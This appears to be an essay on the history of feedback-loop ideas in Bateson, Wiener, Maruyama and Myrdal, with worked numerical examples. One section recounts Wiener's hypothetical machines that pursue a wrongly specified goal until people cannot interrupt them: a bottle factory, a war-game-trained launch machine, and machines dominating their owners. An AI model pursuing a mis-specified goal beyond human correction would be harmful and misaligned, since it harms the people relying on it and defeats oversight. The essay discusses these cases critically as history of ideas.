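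Bateson also doubted exponential curves for another reason. He suspected that contests between people build to a climax and then subside, as sex does, and that the hope of this release draws people into fights they would otherwise have the sense to avoid. He thought this hope was often a strong factor in war, although very few participants in a modern war get the release. If he was right, some runaways end on their own, though not necessarily before they do damage.

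### Bali

Bateson went to Bali with his wife, the anthropologist Margaret Mead, straight after finishing *Naven*. In his 1949 essay, he reported that he did not find schismogenic sequences there. He described these sequences as "regenerative" or "vicious" circles, and took the word "regenerative" from communications engineering.

The most important exception he allowed was between parents and small children. A Balinese mother would start a flirtation with her child, and they would excite each other for a few moments. Just as the child flung its arms round her neck, her attention wandered. The child worked itself up toward a tantrum, which she watched with amusement or brushed aside without anger. Bateson concluded that humans probably have a basic tendency toward cumulative interaction, and that Balinese children learn to distrust it because it never leads anywhere.

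He found the same avoidance of climax in adult life. Two men who had quarrelled would register the quarrel with the Rajah's local representative, agreeing that whoever spoke to the other first would pay a fine or make an offering to the gods. This fixed the hostility at its present level without reconciling them. Nobody could compete for a higher place in the caste system or the village council. A man who left the council's hierarchy and later returned went back to his old position. Storytellers paused every sentence or two for a question from the audience, which broke the tension.

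Even war, as people remembered it, had involved a lot of mutual avoidance. The villagers of Bajoeng Gede explained their old ditch and rampart by saying that if two men quarrelled, one would dig a ditch round his house, and when the other came to fight, he would find the ditch and there would be no fight.

Bateson still had to explain why the Balinese were so busy if their interactions did not escalate. He answered that they valued activity for its own sake and did not try to maximize wealth or prestige. They saved pennies carefully and then spent lavishly on a ceremony. He compared the society to a tightrope walker, who must keep moving to stay up, and cited the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby for the principle that a complex system keeps its steady state only if no variable in it is maximized. On this view, competition is dangerous partly because it reduces people's many values to one or two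 simple quantities, such as money or power, which people can pursue without limit. Bateson thus came close to worrying about goals as well as feedback loops, though he located the trouble in the social setting that teaches people to maximize.

The explanation combines childhood training with adult institutions, and the essay cannot separate their effects. If nobody can compete for rank, adults may avoid rivalry because it is useless, however their mothers raised them. Bateson conceded that the data gave no clue to how the learning happened and left that question to laboratory experiments. His account of war rests on what people said in the late 1930s about wars long past. He also acknowledged a case that fits badly, the Balinese kingdom of Karangasem, which set out to conquer the neighbouring island of Lombok in the early eighteenth century. He supposed that a very different psychology of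 war had developed there, which would mean that the restraint was not a fixed feature of Balinese character.

In Bali, the fine for defying the village did rise steeply. It began small, increased if the offender delayed payment, and became enormous if he seemed to be refusing, when he also lost his membership of the community. If he gave in, the village might excuse part of the fine. This escalation acted as a restraint because only the village could escalate.

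### The Macy conferences and the epilogue of 1958

Bateson wrote that *Naven* had brought him "to the very edge" of cybernetics, but that he had lacked the concept of negative feedback. In 1942, at a meeting of the Macy Foundation, he met Warren McCulloch and Julian Bigelow, who were talking excitedly about feedback. After the war he asked the foundation's Frank Fremont-Smith for a conference on the subject, and learned that Fremont-Smith had just arranged one, with McCulloch as chairman. It was the first of the Macy conferences on cybernetics, which continued until 1953. Their members included Wiener, the mathematician John von Neumann and the ecologist Evelyn Hutchinson.

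Bateson had already described runaway in 1935, so he did not learn of it from the cyberneticians. He never treated it as a discovery. Shores (2009), in *Bateson, Schismogenesis, in Mind and Nature*, reproduces his later remark that people had known of vicious circles since ancient times. The conferences gave him a way to think about stability. As a young anthropologist he had followed a strict taboo against explaining a process by its purpose, so he could not say that a custom existed to hold a society together. From the example of a steam engine with a governor, he learned how a circuit could keep itself steady without appealing to purpose to explain it.

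Bateson returned to schismogenesis in a long epilogue to the second edition of *Naven* in 1958. He wrote that if it were the only process at work, at some point "the society would explode". In 1936 he had suggested that symmetrical and complementary processes might balance each other. He now found this unsatisfactory, because two independent processes would be equal and opposite only by coincidence. In a chemical equilibrium, by contrast, each reaction speeds up as the products of the other accumulate. Bateson asked whether the Iatmul had a similar connection, so that an increase in rivalry would trigger something that corrected it.

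Bateson decided that the naven ceremony connected rivalry to submission. When a young man boasts in front of his mother's brother, he behaves as if the two were equals, and the uncle may reply with naven, an exaggerated show of submission. Because the uncle usually belongs to a different clan, more rivalry between clans should lead to more boasting between nephews and uncles, and so to more ceremonies, which would mend the threatened split. Bateson also looked for a connection in the other direction, from submission to rivalry. The Iatmul associated homosexuality with passivity, and when two small boys in the village of Tambunum did something that looked homosexual to their companions, the companions put sticks in the boys' hands and made them fight.

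The main example could be either positive or negative feedback. In 1936 Bateson had listed the same exchange, the nephew's boast and the uncle's self-abasement, as a "possibly factitious" case of complementary schismogenesis. According to that theory, submission encourages more assertion, so the uncle's reply should make the nephew boast more. It can restrain him only if the display embarrasses him or reminds him of his manners. Bateson suggested something like this when he described naven as a caricature of submission. But the answer depends on how nephews responded, and he gave no count of boasts before and after the uncle's display.

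Bateson's definition of a self-correcting circle has a related weakness. In both the Bali essay and the epilogue, a circle is self-correcting if it has at least one link in which more of one thing leads to less of another, but two such links cancel out. In complementary schismogenesis, A's assertiveness lowers B's, and B's lower assertiveness raises A's. The loop has two reversing links and still runs away.

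Bateson accepted that he had not shown that naven stabilizes Iatmul society. Showing this would take a statistical study of whether rivalry between clans produces more ceremonies and whether the ceremonies have a calming effect, and he expected such a study to be extremely difficult. His general argument is harder to dismiss. Anthropologists can only visit societies that have not yet collapsed, so something must be restraining the vicious circles in them, though not necessarily the ceremony they are studying.

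The epilogue also explained something the theory of escalation had left out, which was why a quarrel continues after its original cause has gone. People learn from an exchange what kind of exchange to expect, whereas an amplifier retains nothing from its feedback once someone switches it off. Someone who has had to compete with one neighbour comes to expect competition, perhaps from everybody, and behaves in a way that teaches other people to expect it too. The handbook entry *Gregory Bateson* quotes his 1978 definition, which makes learning central by describing schismogenesis as directional change "in a learning system".

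### Can anyone measure it?

In 1936 Bateson had hoped that in some fairly isolated case a single detail of behaviour might serve as an index, so that somebody could plot the curve. War casualties are one possible index. In *The Vietnam War as a Richardson Process*, Lowe and Alcock (1969) substituted total casualties for arms spending and found that Richardson's equations described the escalation. They did not confirm their broader hypothesis that an escalating limited war is less calculated and more irrational than a declared one. The fitted curve also does not show how each side was reacting to the other, which schismogenesis is supposed to explain.

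Bateson said that *Naven* had "fallen flat on its face" when it first came out. Thomassen (2010), in *Schismogenesis and schismogenetic processes*, credits the 1972 collection with making the idea better known, and argues that students of politics have neglected it. His examples include ethnic conflicts, feuds, the contest between left and right in Italy since 1994, and disputes between hunters and conservationists. He also cites the political scientist Ottar Brox on military responses to terrorism. When bombing fails to reduce terrorism, its supporters conclude that more bombs are necessary, and the bombing provokes more terrorism. The loop runs away because each attempted correction increases the problem it was meant to reduce.

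Thomassen also proposes amending Bateson's definition of schismogenesis as growing differentiation. He argues that rivals often become more alike, because each copies the worst features of the other. The equations support him. When both sides want a lead, the gap between them disappears while both levels rise. The two sides grow apart only in complementary relationships.

Thomassen finds schismogenesis between vegans and meat eaters and between rival schools of philosophy. If the term applies to nearly every lasting disagreement, it does little to help predict which ones will get worse. That prediction requires knowing how strongly each side responds to the other and what damps the response, and few of these cases include measurements of either.

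Some of Bateson's followers might consider such numbers irrelevant. *Toward Batesonian sociocybernetics* (2007) attributes to him the view that systems are creations of the observer, who cuts them more or less arbitrarily out of a continuous web of processes. This makes measurement harder but not pointless. An observer who looks only at two boasting clans may find a loop with a gain above 1, while another who includes the uncles and their ceremonies may find a loop that settles. Both could be right about the part they examined, but they would need to look at the wider loop to judge whether the village is likely to break up.

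## Wiener on a society without regulators, 1948 to 1964

Bateson assumed that a society which had lasted must contain something that restrained its vicious circles, and he looked for it in ceremonies. Norbert Wiener looked at the large modern societies of the 1940s and found very few such restraints. In the eighth chapter of *Cybernetics* (1948), he counted the "extreme lack of efficient homeostatic processes" among the most surprising facts about the body politic. A homeostatic process uses negative feedback to hold a quantity within limits, as the body does with its temperature. A society without such processes may drift or lurch from one state to another without running away, and most of what Wiener feared in 1948 was of this sort.

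### The market as a game

Wiener thought the evidence was against the belief, held by many Americans, that free competition regulates itself. On that view, buyers and sellers who each pursue their own advantage will keep prices steady and serve the common good. Wiener argued that the market is a game like Monopoly, and falls under the theory of games that von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Their theory assumes that every player is perfectly intelligent and wants the largest expected gain. For two players, it often gives one definite way to play. Three or more players can gain by forming coalitions, but Wiener held that these generally end in betrayal.

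Wiener gave no worked example, but a simple one involves three traders, A, B and C, who divide £90 by majority vote. Any two of them can change the division whenever they like.

| Vote | Coalition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | B and C | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | A and C | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| 4 | A and B | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | B and C | 0 | 45 | 45 |

In every vote both members of the new coalition do better than before, and this can go on indefinitely. However the traders divide the money, at least one of them has some of it, so the other two have less than £90 between them and can both gain by leaving him out.

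The game is unstable, but it contains no positive feedback. In a positive-feedback loop, B's rise from £45 to £50 would cause a further rise. Here it makes B an expensive partner, and the other two drop him. The total stays at £90 and the swings don't grow, but nothing brings the traders back to any particular division.

Wiener wrote that if the "hucksters" tire of fighting and agree to live in peace, the greatest reward goes to whoever breaks the agreement at the right moment. He saw the same pattern in the business cycle, in the alternation of dictatorship and revolution, and in wars that everyone loses. He admitted that real players are rarely all clever and unprincipled, since most markets contain fools as well as knaves. The knaves use opinion polls and radio ratings to predict how the fools will behave, to the fools' disadvantage.

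### What is left of the argument

The three traders can take each other's money by voting, which people in a market normally can't do. Suppose three farmers would each sell a horse for £10 or more, and two buyers would each pay up to £20 for one. At any price above £10, the farmer left without a sale can undercut the others. At £10 no group can do better by dealing among themselves, so the bargaining stops. In 1963 the economists Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved more generally that, under standard assumptions, as the number of traders grows, the only outcomes that no coalition can upset are those of ordinary competitive prices. Wiener had expected more traders to make a market less determinate, and he was wrong about this kind of market.

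Wiener had a stronger case against the "stable dynamics of prices". Even when some set of prices would balance supply and demand, the market may never reach it. In 1960 Scarf constructed imaginary economies in which prices rise when demand exceeds supply, fall when supply exceeds demand, and circle the balance forever without settling.

The claim that betrayal wins also depends on how often the players expect to meet. Suppose n firms agree on a high price and share the profit equally. A firm that undercuts the rest takes the whole profit for one year, after which a price war leaves everybody with nothing. Let d be the value a firm puts on a pound of next year's profit, compared with a pound now. Keeping the agreement pays if

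d ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Patient people in small groups can therefore cooperate without outside authority, because the threat of retaliation works as negative feedback. In large groups Wiener's pessimism looks more reasonable. But he confused the instability of coalitions with instability of prices. When a cartel breaks up, its customers pay less, so betrayal among sellers helps keep prices down.

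Wiener later weakened the argument himself. He wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that neither war nor business competition has a complete theory of von Neumann's kind. Nelson and Napoleon won by knowing the habits and limitations of particular opponents, and would have done worse if they had assumed a perfect enemy. Wiener's last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), includes only a paragraph on Benoit Mandelbrot's work on commodity markets. Mandelbrot had found that traders' attention to the market's irregularities produces further fluctuations, much wilder than the usual smooth models allow. Buying because the price has risen is positive feedback, and it explains a boom and crash better than a theory of coalitions does.

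Competition doesn't guarantee stability, so Wiener was right to reject the belief that it does. But his 1948 conclusion that there is "no homeostasis whatever" goes too far. When bread is short, its price rises and more bakers find it worth baking, which eases the shortage.

### Villages and newspapers

Wiener thought people were capable of regulating themselves. He believed that the average man is fairly sensible about what he sees for himself and fairly generous toward suffering in front of him. A long-established country community therefore looks after its unfortunate members, maintains its roads, and forgives people who have offended once or twice. If a man makes a habit of cheating his neighbours, they show their disapproval until he has to leave. This is negative feedback, since more cheating brings more resistance. Wiener thought it worked equally well in highly literate communities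 and in what he called villages of "primitive savages", where customs that seem repugnant to outsiders may help keep life steady.

In a large society the same man can escape. Wealth protects him from hunger, anonymity protects him from public opinion, and libel law and the ownership of newspapers protect him from criticism. The press, radio, cinema, schools and churches ought to do for millions of people what gossip does for a village. Wiener argued that three pressures prevent this:

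- Profitable outlets drive out unprofitable ones.
- The owners are rich and naturally express the opinions of the rich.
- Control of an outlet is a route to power, so it attracts people who want power.

He considered this the most important force working against social homeostasis. Unlike the market game, which has no regulator, a large society has something that could regulate it, but the people who most need restraining have taken control of it.

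Rising costs made the problem worse. In his popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener recalled a time when almost anyone could get a hearing through a small press. Presses, paper and syndicated news had since become more expensive. Films cost so much that producers worried less about whether many people would love them than about whether anyone would refuse to show them. As a result, the public got more copies of less material.

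By Wiener's definition, what one person knows belongs to the community only if it changes that person's behaviour in a way that others notice and act on. A large society may therefore hold less information than a village, however much its members know individually. He wrote that the State is "stupider than most of its components", as a wolf pack is, though he hoped to a lesser extent.

Wiener's complaint about the media was about the loss of a steadying influence, not about growth that feeds on itself. Adding that power buys newspapers and newspapers bring more power would make it an argument about runaway feedback, and Wiener came close to saying this.

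Wiener's evidence is thin, since he did not compare actual villages with cities. Bateson's Iatmul villages also fit the contrast badly, because Bateson thought that only something like the naven ceremony kept their rival clans from splitting. Wiener conceded that public opinion in a small place can be oppressive. The pressure that drives out a cheat can also drive out someone who is merely unusual, so a very stable community may still treat some of its members badly.

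### Two spirals

Wiener's clearest case of runaway feedback was weapons research. After the war he refused to do any more military work, and in the seventh chapter of the 1954 edition he explained where he thought such work was leading. A government with a new weapon sees what it could do to an enemy and what an enemy could do to it. It then pays for research into defences, which leads to new weapons and new dangers. For example, the wartime work at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge had made protection from radiation an urgent question perhaps twenty years early. Each terrifying discovery increased the need for another, and he saw no end to "this vast apocalyptic spiral".

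Wiener thought secrecy could not break the circle, because anyone can investigate the laws of nature, and a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it. The only secret about the atomic bomb worth keeping was therefore that it could be built, and the United States had revealed that. He concluded that in the long run there is no difference between arming ourselves and arming our enemies.

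In Richardson's model of an arms race, each nation reacts to what the other has built. Wiener's picture differs slightly, because he described the enemy as Russia for the moment, but even more as the reflection of ourselves in a mirage. Suppose a country adds arms each year equal to 30 percent of its enemy's stock, and cuts its own stock by 20 percent because of the cost. The enemy only copies the country, so it has whatever the country had earlier. If copying is instant, arms grow at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year and double in about 7 years. If copying takes ten years, arms still grow, but they take about 25 years to double.

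Secrecy does slow the spiral in this calculation, though Wiener did not credit it with that effect. He would have answered that it also slows one's own side. An integral equation he had helped to solve came up in three separate wartime projects, and because scientists on different projects could not talk to each other, they in effect had to discover the solution three times. He put the delay at six months to a year, and probably considerably more.

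He expected the process to continue until it had drained the country's intellectual resources, "barring a new awareness on the part of our leaders". Leaders did show some new awareness. In 1963, the year before Wiener died, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop most nuclear tests, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than three-quarters since its peak in the mid-1980s. Wiener was wrong that the spiral had no end, at least in the number of weapons, though research on new ones has continued.

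Wiener's other spiral was in the brain. He disclaimed any expertise in psychiatry, but in *Cybernetics* he suggested that some mental disorders might be disorders of circulating memory. Signals that travel round a closed chain of neurons are unlikely to stay steady for long. They either die out or draw in more neurons. In severe anxiety, he thought, a worry may occupy so much of the brain that too little remains for ordinary thought. The neurons not yet involved are then less active, which makes them easier to recruit. Eventually the worry enters permanent memory. The process could start from something trivial, and it stops growing only when the patient is already ill.

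Wiener described electric shock treatment as a crude way to interrupt a mental "vicious circle", and psychotherapy as a way to reach the older memories that might start it again. Lobotomy also seemed to reduce worry, but by damaging the patient's capacity to worry. He suspected that lobotomy's popularity had something to do with making patients easier to look after, and remarked that killing them would make their care easier still. He offered the circle of worry as a suggestion, without measurements to support it.

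The historian Steve Heims, who wrote an introduction to *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1989, observed that Wiener tended to see positive feedback as only disruptive and destructive. Both of Wiener's spirals fit this observation. Heims contrasted Wiener's view with later work by the Belgian group around Ilya Prigogine, which found that a system pushed far from equilibrium may settle into a new, more complex order.

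### Why Wiener expected no cure from social science

Bateson and Margaret Mead urged Wiener to devote much of his energy to social and economic problems, which they considered desperately urgent. He sympathized but refused. He compared their hopes to the mice's plan to bell the cat, which would help the mice if one of them could attach the bell. He also thought nobody could guarantee that power would not return to the people who wanted it most.

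He also doubted that the knowledge was obtainable. Good statistics need a long run of data under constant conditions, and social conditions change too quickly to provide one. Figures for the steel industry from before and after the Bessemer process, which made steel cheap, do not really describe the same industry. Investigators can also change what they study. An astronomer can't disturb a star, but a study of the stock market may upset the market, and Wiener suspected that no community was ever quite the same after his anthropologist friends had visited it. He expected social science never to be accurate to more than a very few decimal places, and thought that much would have to be left to historians.

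By 1964 Wiener had become harsher, accusing economists of dressing up vague ideas in the mathematics of 1850 without asking how anyone measured the quantities in their equations. He compared the economic game, whose rules change every ten years or so, to the Queen's croquet in *Alice in Wonderland*. He wanted cybernetic ideas tested in engineering and biology before anyone applied them to a subject as formless as economics.

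These are good reasons to distrust forecasts, and they count against his own use of game theory in 1948. They are weaker reasons to give up on regulation. A thermostat works without predicting the weather, and a central bank or a health inspector may similarly do some good with data too poor for physics, provided that the correction isn't too strong or too late. Wiener's question about the cat is harder to answer, because better data would not settle who should be in charge of regulation.

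### Machines that do exactly what they are told

Wiener wrote about missing regulators and spirals, but he also feared machines that pursue a goal. This sets him apart from thinkers who feared runaway processes and trusted such machines. His article in *Science* in May 1960 grew out of a lecture he had given the previous December. Its main example was a checkers (draughts) program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM.

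A simple game-playing program scores each legal move on weighted factors, such as pieces won and freedom to move, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also periodically reviews past games and changes the weights to those that best fit the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, the checkers machine could beat the man who had programmed it. He inferred that programmers can lose track of why a machine acts as it does. They might eventually work it out, but a fast machine could finish its task first, just as a car may hit a wall before a slow driver brakes.

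This becomes dangerous if someone has given the machine the wrong goal. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules of the game did not count national survival, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. People who use a machine they can't interrupt, he wrote, had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

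He illustrated this with *The Monkey's Paw*, a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a couple wish for £200 on a magic charm and receive it as compensation for their son's death. In 1964 Wiener argued that literal obedience had done less harm in the past because people usually reach a goal in stages, compare each result with what they wanted, and turn back if something is wrong, so the feedback "goes through us". A machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished removes the chance to turn back. He would not have liked to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He thought fail-safe devices were useful only against dangers that somebody had already recognized.

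None of these dangers requires amplification. The bottle factory can ruin its owner while making a constant thousand bottles a day. The war machine may reach victory and stop, as the 1943 account of purpose would have it, and still do harm because of how its programmers defined victory. The machine also differs from Wiener's market, where nothing steers at all, because it steers accurately toward the wrong goal. But the factory, like the market, lacks a regulator if its owner doesn't look at the inventory for six months, and Wiener's remedy, a person who can see what is happening and intervene in time, is again negative feedback.

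Wiener mixed this fear with a different one, that machines might come to dominate people as clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman owners. He argued that a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. This second fear is about too little obedience, whereas the machine in the bottle factory is too obedient, so a reply to one fear may not answer the other.

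Samuel replied in *Science* that September, in a piece excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie". It has no will, and apart from occasional malfunctions, only what people put into it comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by the programmer's rules.

This is a fair answer to the fear of a rebellious slave, but a much weaker one to the problem of the bottle factory, which also has no will and follows its instructions perfectly. Wiener's difficulty arises from Samuel's "subsidiary" intentions. The programmer supplied the rule for adjusting the checkers program's weights but not the resulting weights, and a person can write a rule without foreseeing all its consequences. On this point the two men disagreed more about how well programmers understand their own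 instructions than about how machines work.

Samuel had not changed his mind two decades later. Commenting on an earlier paper of Wiener's in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later attitude an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged his fears largely unjustified. He preferred Wiener's view of 1952, which saw no great harm in computers and held that their only danger was to embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings". The bottle factory embodies exactly such a shortcoming, although the 1952 view sounds milder than the 1960 article. Between the two papers, machines had begun to learn, and Samuel's program was Wiener's chief evidence.

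The good record of computers up to 1981 is also weak evidence against a warning about fast machines that nobody can interrupt, since few computers then had that much control. The stock market crash of May 2010 supports part of what Wiener said. American share indexes fell by nearly 1,000 points within minutes, in a chain reaction later blamed on trading programs. Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017) connects the crash with his remark about the driver and the wall. The crash also combined dangers that he had described separately, because programs following their instructions drove the market down faster than people could step in.

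## Maruyama's second cybernetics, 1963

Wiener mostly treated positive feedback as a danger, but Magoroh Maruyama, a social scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought it had produced cities, cultures and living species. In *The Second Cybernetics* (1963), he complained that cybernetics had become the science of thermostats, body temperature and automatic steering. Cyberneticians studied loops that counteract deviations and paid much less attention to loops that amplify them, which he found everywhere, from compound interest to international conflict.

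Maruyama called the study of deviation-counteracting loops the first cybernetics and the study of deviation-amplifying loops the second. He named the two processes "morphostasis" (keeping a form) and "morphogenesis" (the birth of a form). Biologists already used "morphogenesis" for the growth of an embryo into an adult, and he wanted to keep that sense. Bateson's term for much the same kind of amplifying loop, "schismogenesis", means the birth of a split, which makes the process sound destructive, while Maruyama's term makes it sound creative.

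In a 1988 commentary, Maruyama traced the idea to Japan, where he thought people took growing variety for granted in garden design and cosmology. As a postgraduate in Sweden, he was puzzled that Europeans did not find it natural, and he blamed their training in the logic of Aristotle and Descartes. In 1957 he began writing mathematical papers on amplifying interactions for Swedish seminars, and the Italian journal *Methodos* published a long version in 1960. By 1962 he was "somewhat fed up" that Wiener's approach still prevailed, so he wrote a simpler paper without the mathematics. Ten American journals rejected it before *American Scientist* accepted it.

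Maruyama's cultural explanation is hard to reconcile with the paper, because its main economic example comes from a Swede, Gunnar Myrdal, who had published the idea when Maruyama was about 15.

### A crack in a rock and a city on a plain

Maruyama's simplest example is a crack in a rock. A little water collects in the crack, freezes and widens it, so the crack then holds more water. Eventually small organisms live there, their remains accumulate, and a tree takes root and widens the crack further.

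The next example is a large plain that is equally good for farming everywhere. A farmer happens to settle at one spot, and others follow. One of them opens a tool shop, which becomes a meeting place, and somebody sets up a food stand next to it. A village grows there and makes it easier to sell crops, so more farms appear around it. The farms need industry, and the village becomes a city. Maruyama located the cause of the city in the loop between farms and village, rather than in the site or the first farmer. A historian would find no geographical advantage in the site, and the first farmer could have settled anywhere.

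Maruyama concluded from this that similar conditions can lead to dissimilar results, even without chance. Scientists usually look to heredity or surroundings to explain why two people are very different, but he argued that there may be no difference of matching size to find. If two plains differ in some respect by one part in a million, and the difference doubles every year, after 20 years it is about as large as the quantity itself.

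"Similar" here has to mean nearly the same. Maruyama accepted that identical starting conditions produce identical results, so he had not overturned determinism. The mathematician Henri Poincaré had already made this point in 1908, when he wrote that very small differences at the start can produce very great ones at the end, and the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published his equations for such a system in 1963. Maruyama's contribution was to apply the point to history and personality.

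He also considered processes that involve chance, where feedback may turn a small, quite likely deviation into a large one that would otherwise be extremely unlikely. Suppose two equally good sites have one farm each, and 100 more farmers arrive one at a time, with nobody planning where they settle. If each tosses a coin to choose a site, the chance that at least 90 of them end up at the same one is roughly 1 in 30 million billion. If the chance of choosing a site is instead proportional to the number of farms already there, it is about 1 in 5.

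Real plains are rarely uniform. Richmond, Virginia, grew up at the falls of the James River because boats could go no further, and amplification helps explain why it remained a city after river traffic stopped mattering.

A growing city also discourages another one next door, because each needs land around it, just as one swimming pool discourages people from opening a second beside it. Maruyama treated this negative feedback as an extra source of variety, but his example seems to need it as well as positive feedback. If villages grew without limit and never held each other back, they would eventually cover the whole plain and make it uniform again.

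### Myrdal's cumulative causation

Economists had long used both kinds of loop. According to Maruyama, many once argued that it was useless to raise the incomes of the poor, because they would have more children and sink back to their old standard of living. This argument describes negative feedback, and it supported a policy of leaving things alone. Economists also knew that the more capital people have, the faster it grows, which is positive feedback.

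In *An American Dilemma*, Myrdal (1944) based a study of race in the United States on a form of positive feedback he called cumulative causation. White prejudice and discrimination keep black Americans' living standards low, and white people then treat the low standards as support for their prejudice. The two may balance for a time, but only by accident. If either changes, the other reinforces the first change, and the whole system moves in the same direction "but much further".

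People usually called such a process a vicious circle. Myrdal preferred "the principle of cumulation", because the loop can also improve things. A rise in black employment raises incomes, which improve housing, health and education, which make it easier to get work. Prejudice can be the starting point too. Myrdal reported that when a wartime employer or a trade union got white workers to work beside black ones, prejudice often adjusted to the new arrangement. According to *An American Dilemma*, no factor in such a system is the "primary cause", so there is no cure-all, but a reformer can begin almost anywhere.

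Myrdal added that if the original push ended after a while, the change would remain or even continue. That depends on the loop gain, which he did not estimate. Suppose a one-point rise in living standards reduces prejudice enough to produce a further half-point rise. A permanent programme then achieves twice its direct effect, but when the programme ends, the whole improvement fades. The improvement outlasts the push only if the loop gain is 1 or more. A government that assumes a high loop gain and ends the programme early may waste most of its money.

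The sign of a link can also vary. Where white people resented their black neighbours' success, a rise in black living standards would have increased hostility, and the loop would have counteracted progress.

Myrdal extended the idea to poor countries in a 1957 book, which Maruyama cited. Kanbur (2018), in *Gunnar Myrdal and Asian Drama in context*, quotes Myrdal's claim in the book that stable equilibrium is normally "a false analogy" for social change. As Maruyama summarized the argument, transport, schools, insurance and welfare spread prosperity through a rich country. In a poor country, a privileged few gather more wealth, while poverty, bad health and inefficient work make each other worse. Free trade similarly favours rich countries over poor ones. The proposed remedy was a planned economy with a strong initial push in a well-chosen direction, after which positive feedback would produce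 development out of proportion to the investment.

Events since then support only part of this. Kanbur points out that China, India, Bangladesh and Vietnam have grown dramatically in recent decades, and that trade has driven Asian growth, which Myrdal did not expect. But some of these countries first protected their industries and moved from raw materials to manufactured goods, which looks like a planned push. Myrdal may have been right that development feeds on itself but wrong about the sign of one important link, the effect of trade on growth. He also worried that people who profit from inequality often control the state in poor countries. That leaves open who would give the push, the same difficulty Wiener raised when he asked who would bell the cat.

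### Counting the negative links

Mutual causation requires two elements to influence each other, and an exchange between them doesn't guarantee this. Maruyama imagined an iron company that sells iron to a toolmaker and buys its tools. If the toolmaker can get iron elsewhere and has plenty of other customers, the size of one trade doesn't affect the size of the other. Both firms may still boom together because shipbuilders have moved into the area, and an observer might mistake this for mutual causation.

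To show how to work out the sign of a real loop, he drew a diagram of a city. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two quantities change in the same direction, and a minus sign means that they change in opposite directions. More people produce more garbage, so that link is positive. It stays positive when fewer people produce less. More disease reduces the number of people, so that link is negative. The diagram contains four loops:

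| Loop | Negative links | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| People → modernization → migration to the city → people | 0 | Amplifies |
| People → garbage → bacteria → disease → people | 1 | Counteracts |
| People → modernization → sanitation → disease → people | 2 | Amplifies |
| People → modernization → sanitation → bacteria → disease → people | 2 | Amplifies |

In the garbage loop, a rise in population increases the garbage per area, which leads to more bacteria and more disease, and the population falls. A fall in population has the opposite effects, so the loop counteracts a change in either direction.

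In the shorter sanitation loop, population growth leads to modernization, which improves sanitation. Better sanitation reduces disease, and less disease means more people. The links from sanitation to disease and from disease to population are negative, meaning that they reverse the direction of change. The two reversals cancel, so the loop amplifies the original change. In general, a loop with an even number of negative links amplifies change, and a loop with an odd number counteracts it. The count can start anywhere in the loop, and no element is the first cause. The rule also corrects Bateson's definition, under which a circle was self-correcting if it had at least one negative link.

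Three of the four loops amplify, but this doesn't mean that the city grows. Maruyama wrote that the outcome depends on the strength of each loop. He gave no numbers, but some invented ones show why. Suppose 100 extra people arrive, and each loop eventually adds or removes the following numbers:

| Loop | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration | +60 | +60 | +150 |
| Garbage and disease | −150 | −90 | −90 |
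| Sanitation, acting on disease | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Sanitation, acting on bacteria | +30 | +30 | +30 |
| Total | −40 | +20 | +110 |
| Final effect of the 100 arrivals | 71 extra people | 125 extra people | Runaway growth |

The signs are the same in all three cities. All four loops pass through the population, so their effects add, and the total divided by 100 is the loop gain. In City B positive feedback outweighs negative feedback, but the gain is only 0.2, so the change grows a little and then stops growing. George Richardson later classed positive loops of this kind, such as the multiplier in economics, as systems in which negative feedback is dominant. Maruyama's rule doesn't distinguish these loops from runaway ones.

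Maruyama also noted that a counteracting loop may produce stability or oscillation, depending on its delay and strength. The table assumes that all four loops take equally long. If garbage and disease take twice as long as the others, the population of City A, apparently the safest of the three, swings more widely each time. City B's population also swings, but the swings get smaller.

Judging a system from a diagram of arrows is therefore risky. *Steering without Circe* (2008), an article on reinforcing loops in social systems, warns that people can easily misjudge how strong these loops are and may need computer simulation to work out the consequences. Its example comes from engineering, where the quantities are far easier to measure than modernization.

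The balance can also shift as a system grows. In Maruyama's example, a fortune grows because capital allows investment, which produces more capital. Income tax hardly matters at first, but it takes more of the profits as they rise, until the fortune stops growing. This outcome depends on the tax rate. Suppose capital earns 10 percent a year and the owner spends an amount equal to 4 percent of it. Without tax, the fortune grows by 6 percent a year. A flat tax of 30 percent on profits slows this to 3 percent but never stops it. Growth stops only if the tax rate rises with profits until it reaches 60 percent.

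Maruyama thought that many cultures had developed in a similar way. Amplification first made a people different from its neighbours, and later negative feedback took over and preserved the difference. If so, a visitor to a very stable community can't conclude that it was always stable.

### Moths, embryos and machines that invent

Most of Maruyama's biological examples concern amplification as a source of variety. Animals that tolerate cold a little better than others move somewhere colder, where the climate eliminates those that can't cope. The survivors' descendants can then move somewhere colder still. In another example, predators catch the moths that are easiest to see, so over the generations the moths' camouflage improves, and so does the predators' ability to find them. This is an arms race much like Richardson's, but Maruyama counted it among the ways evolution creates new forms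 and did not ask whether it made the moths safer.

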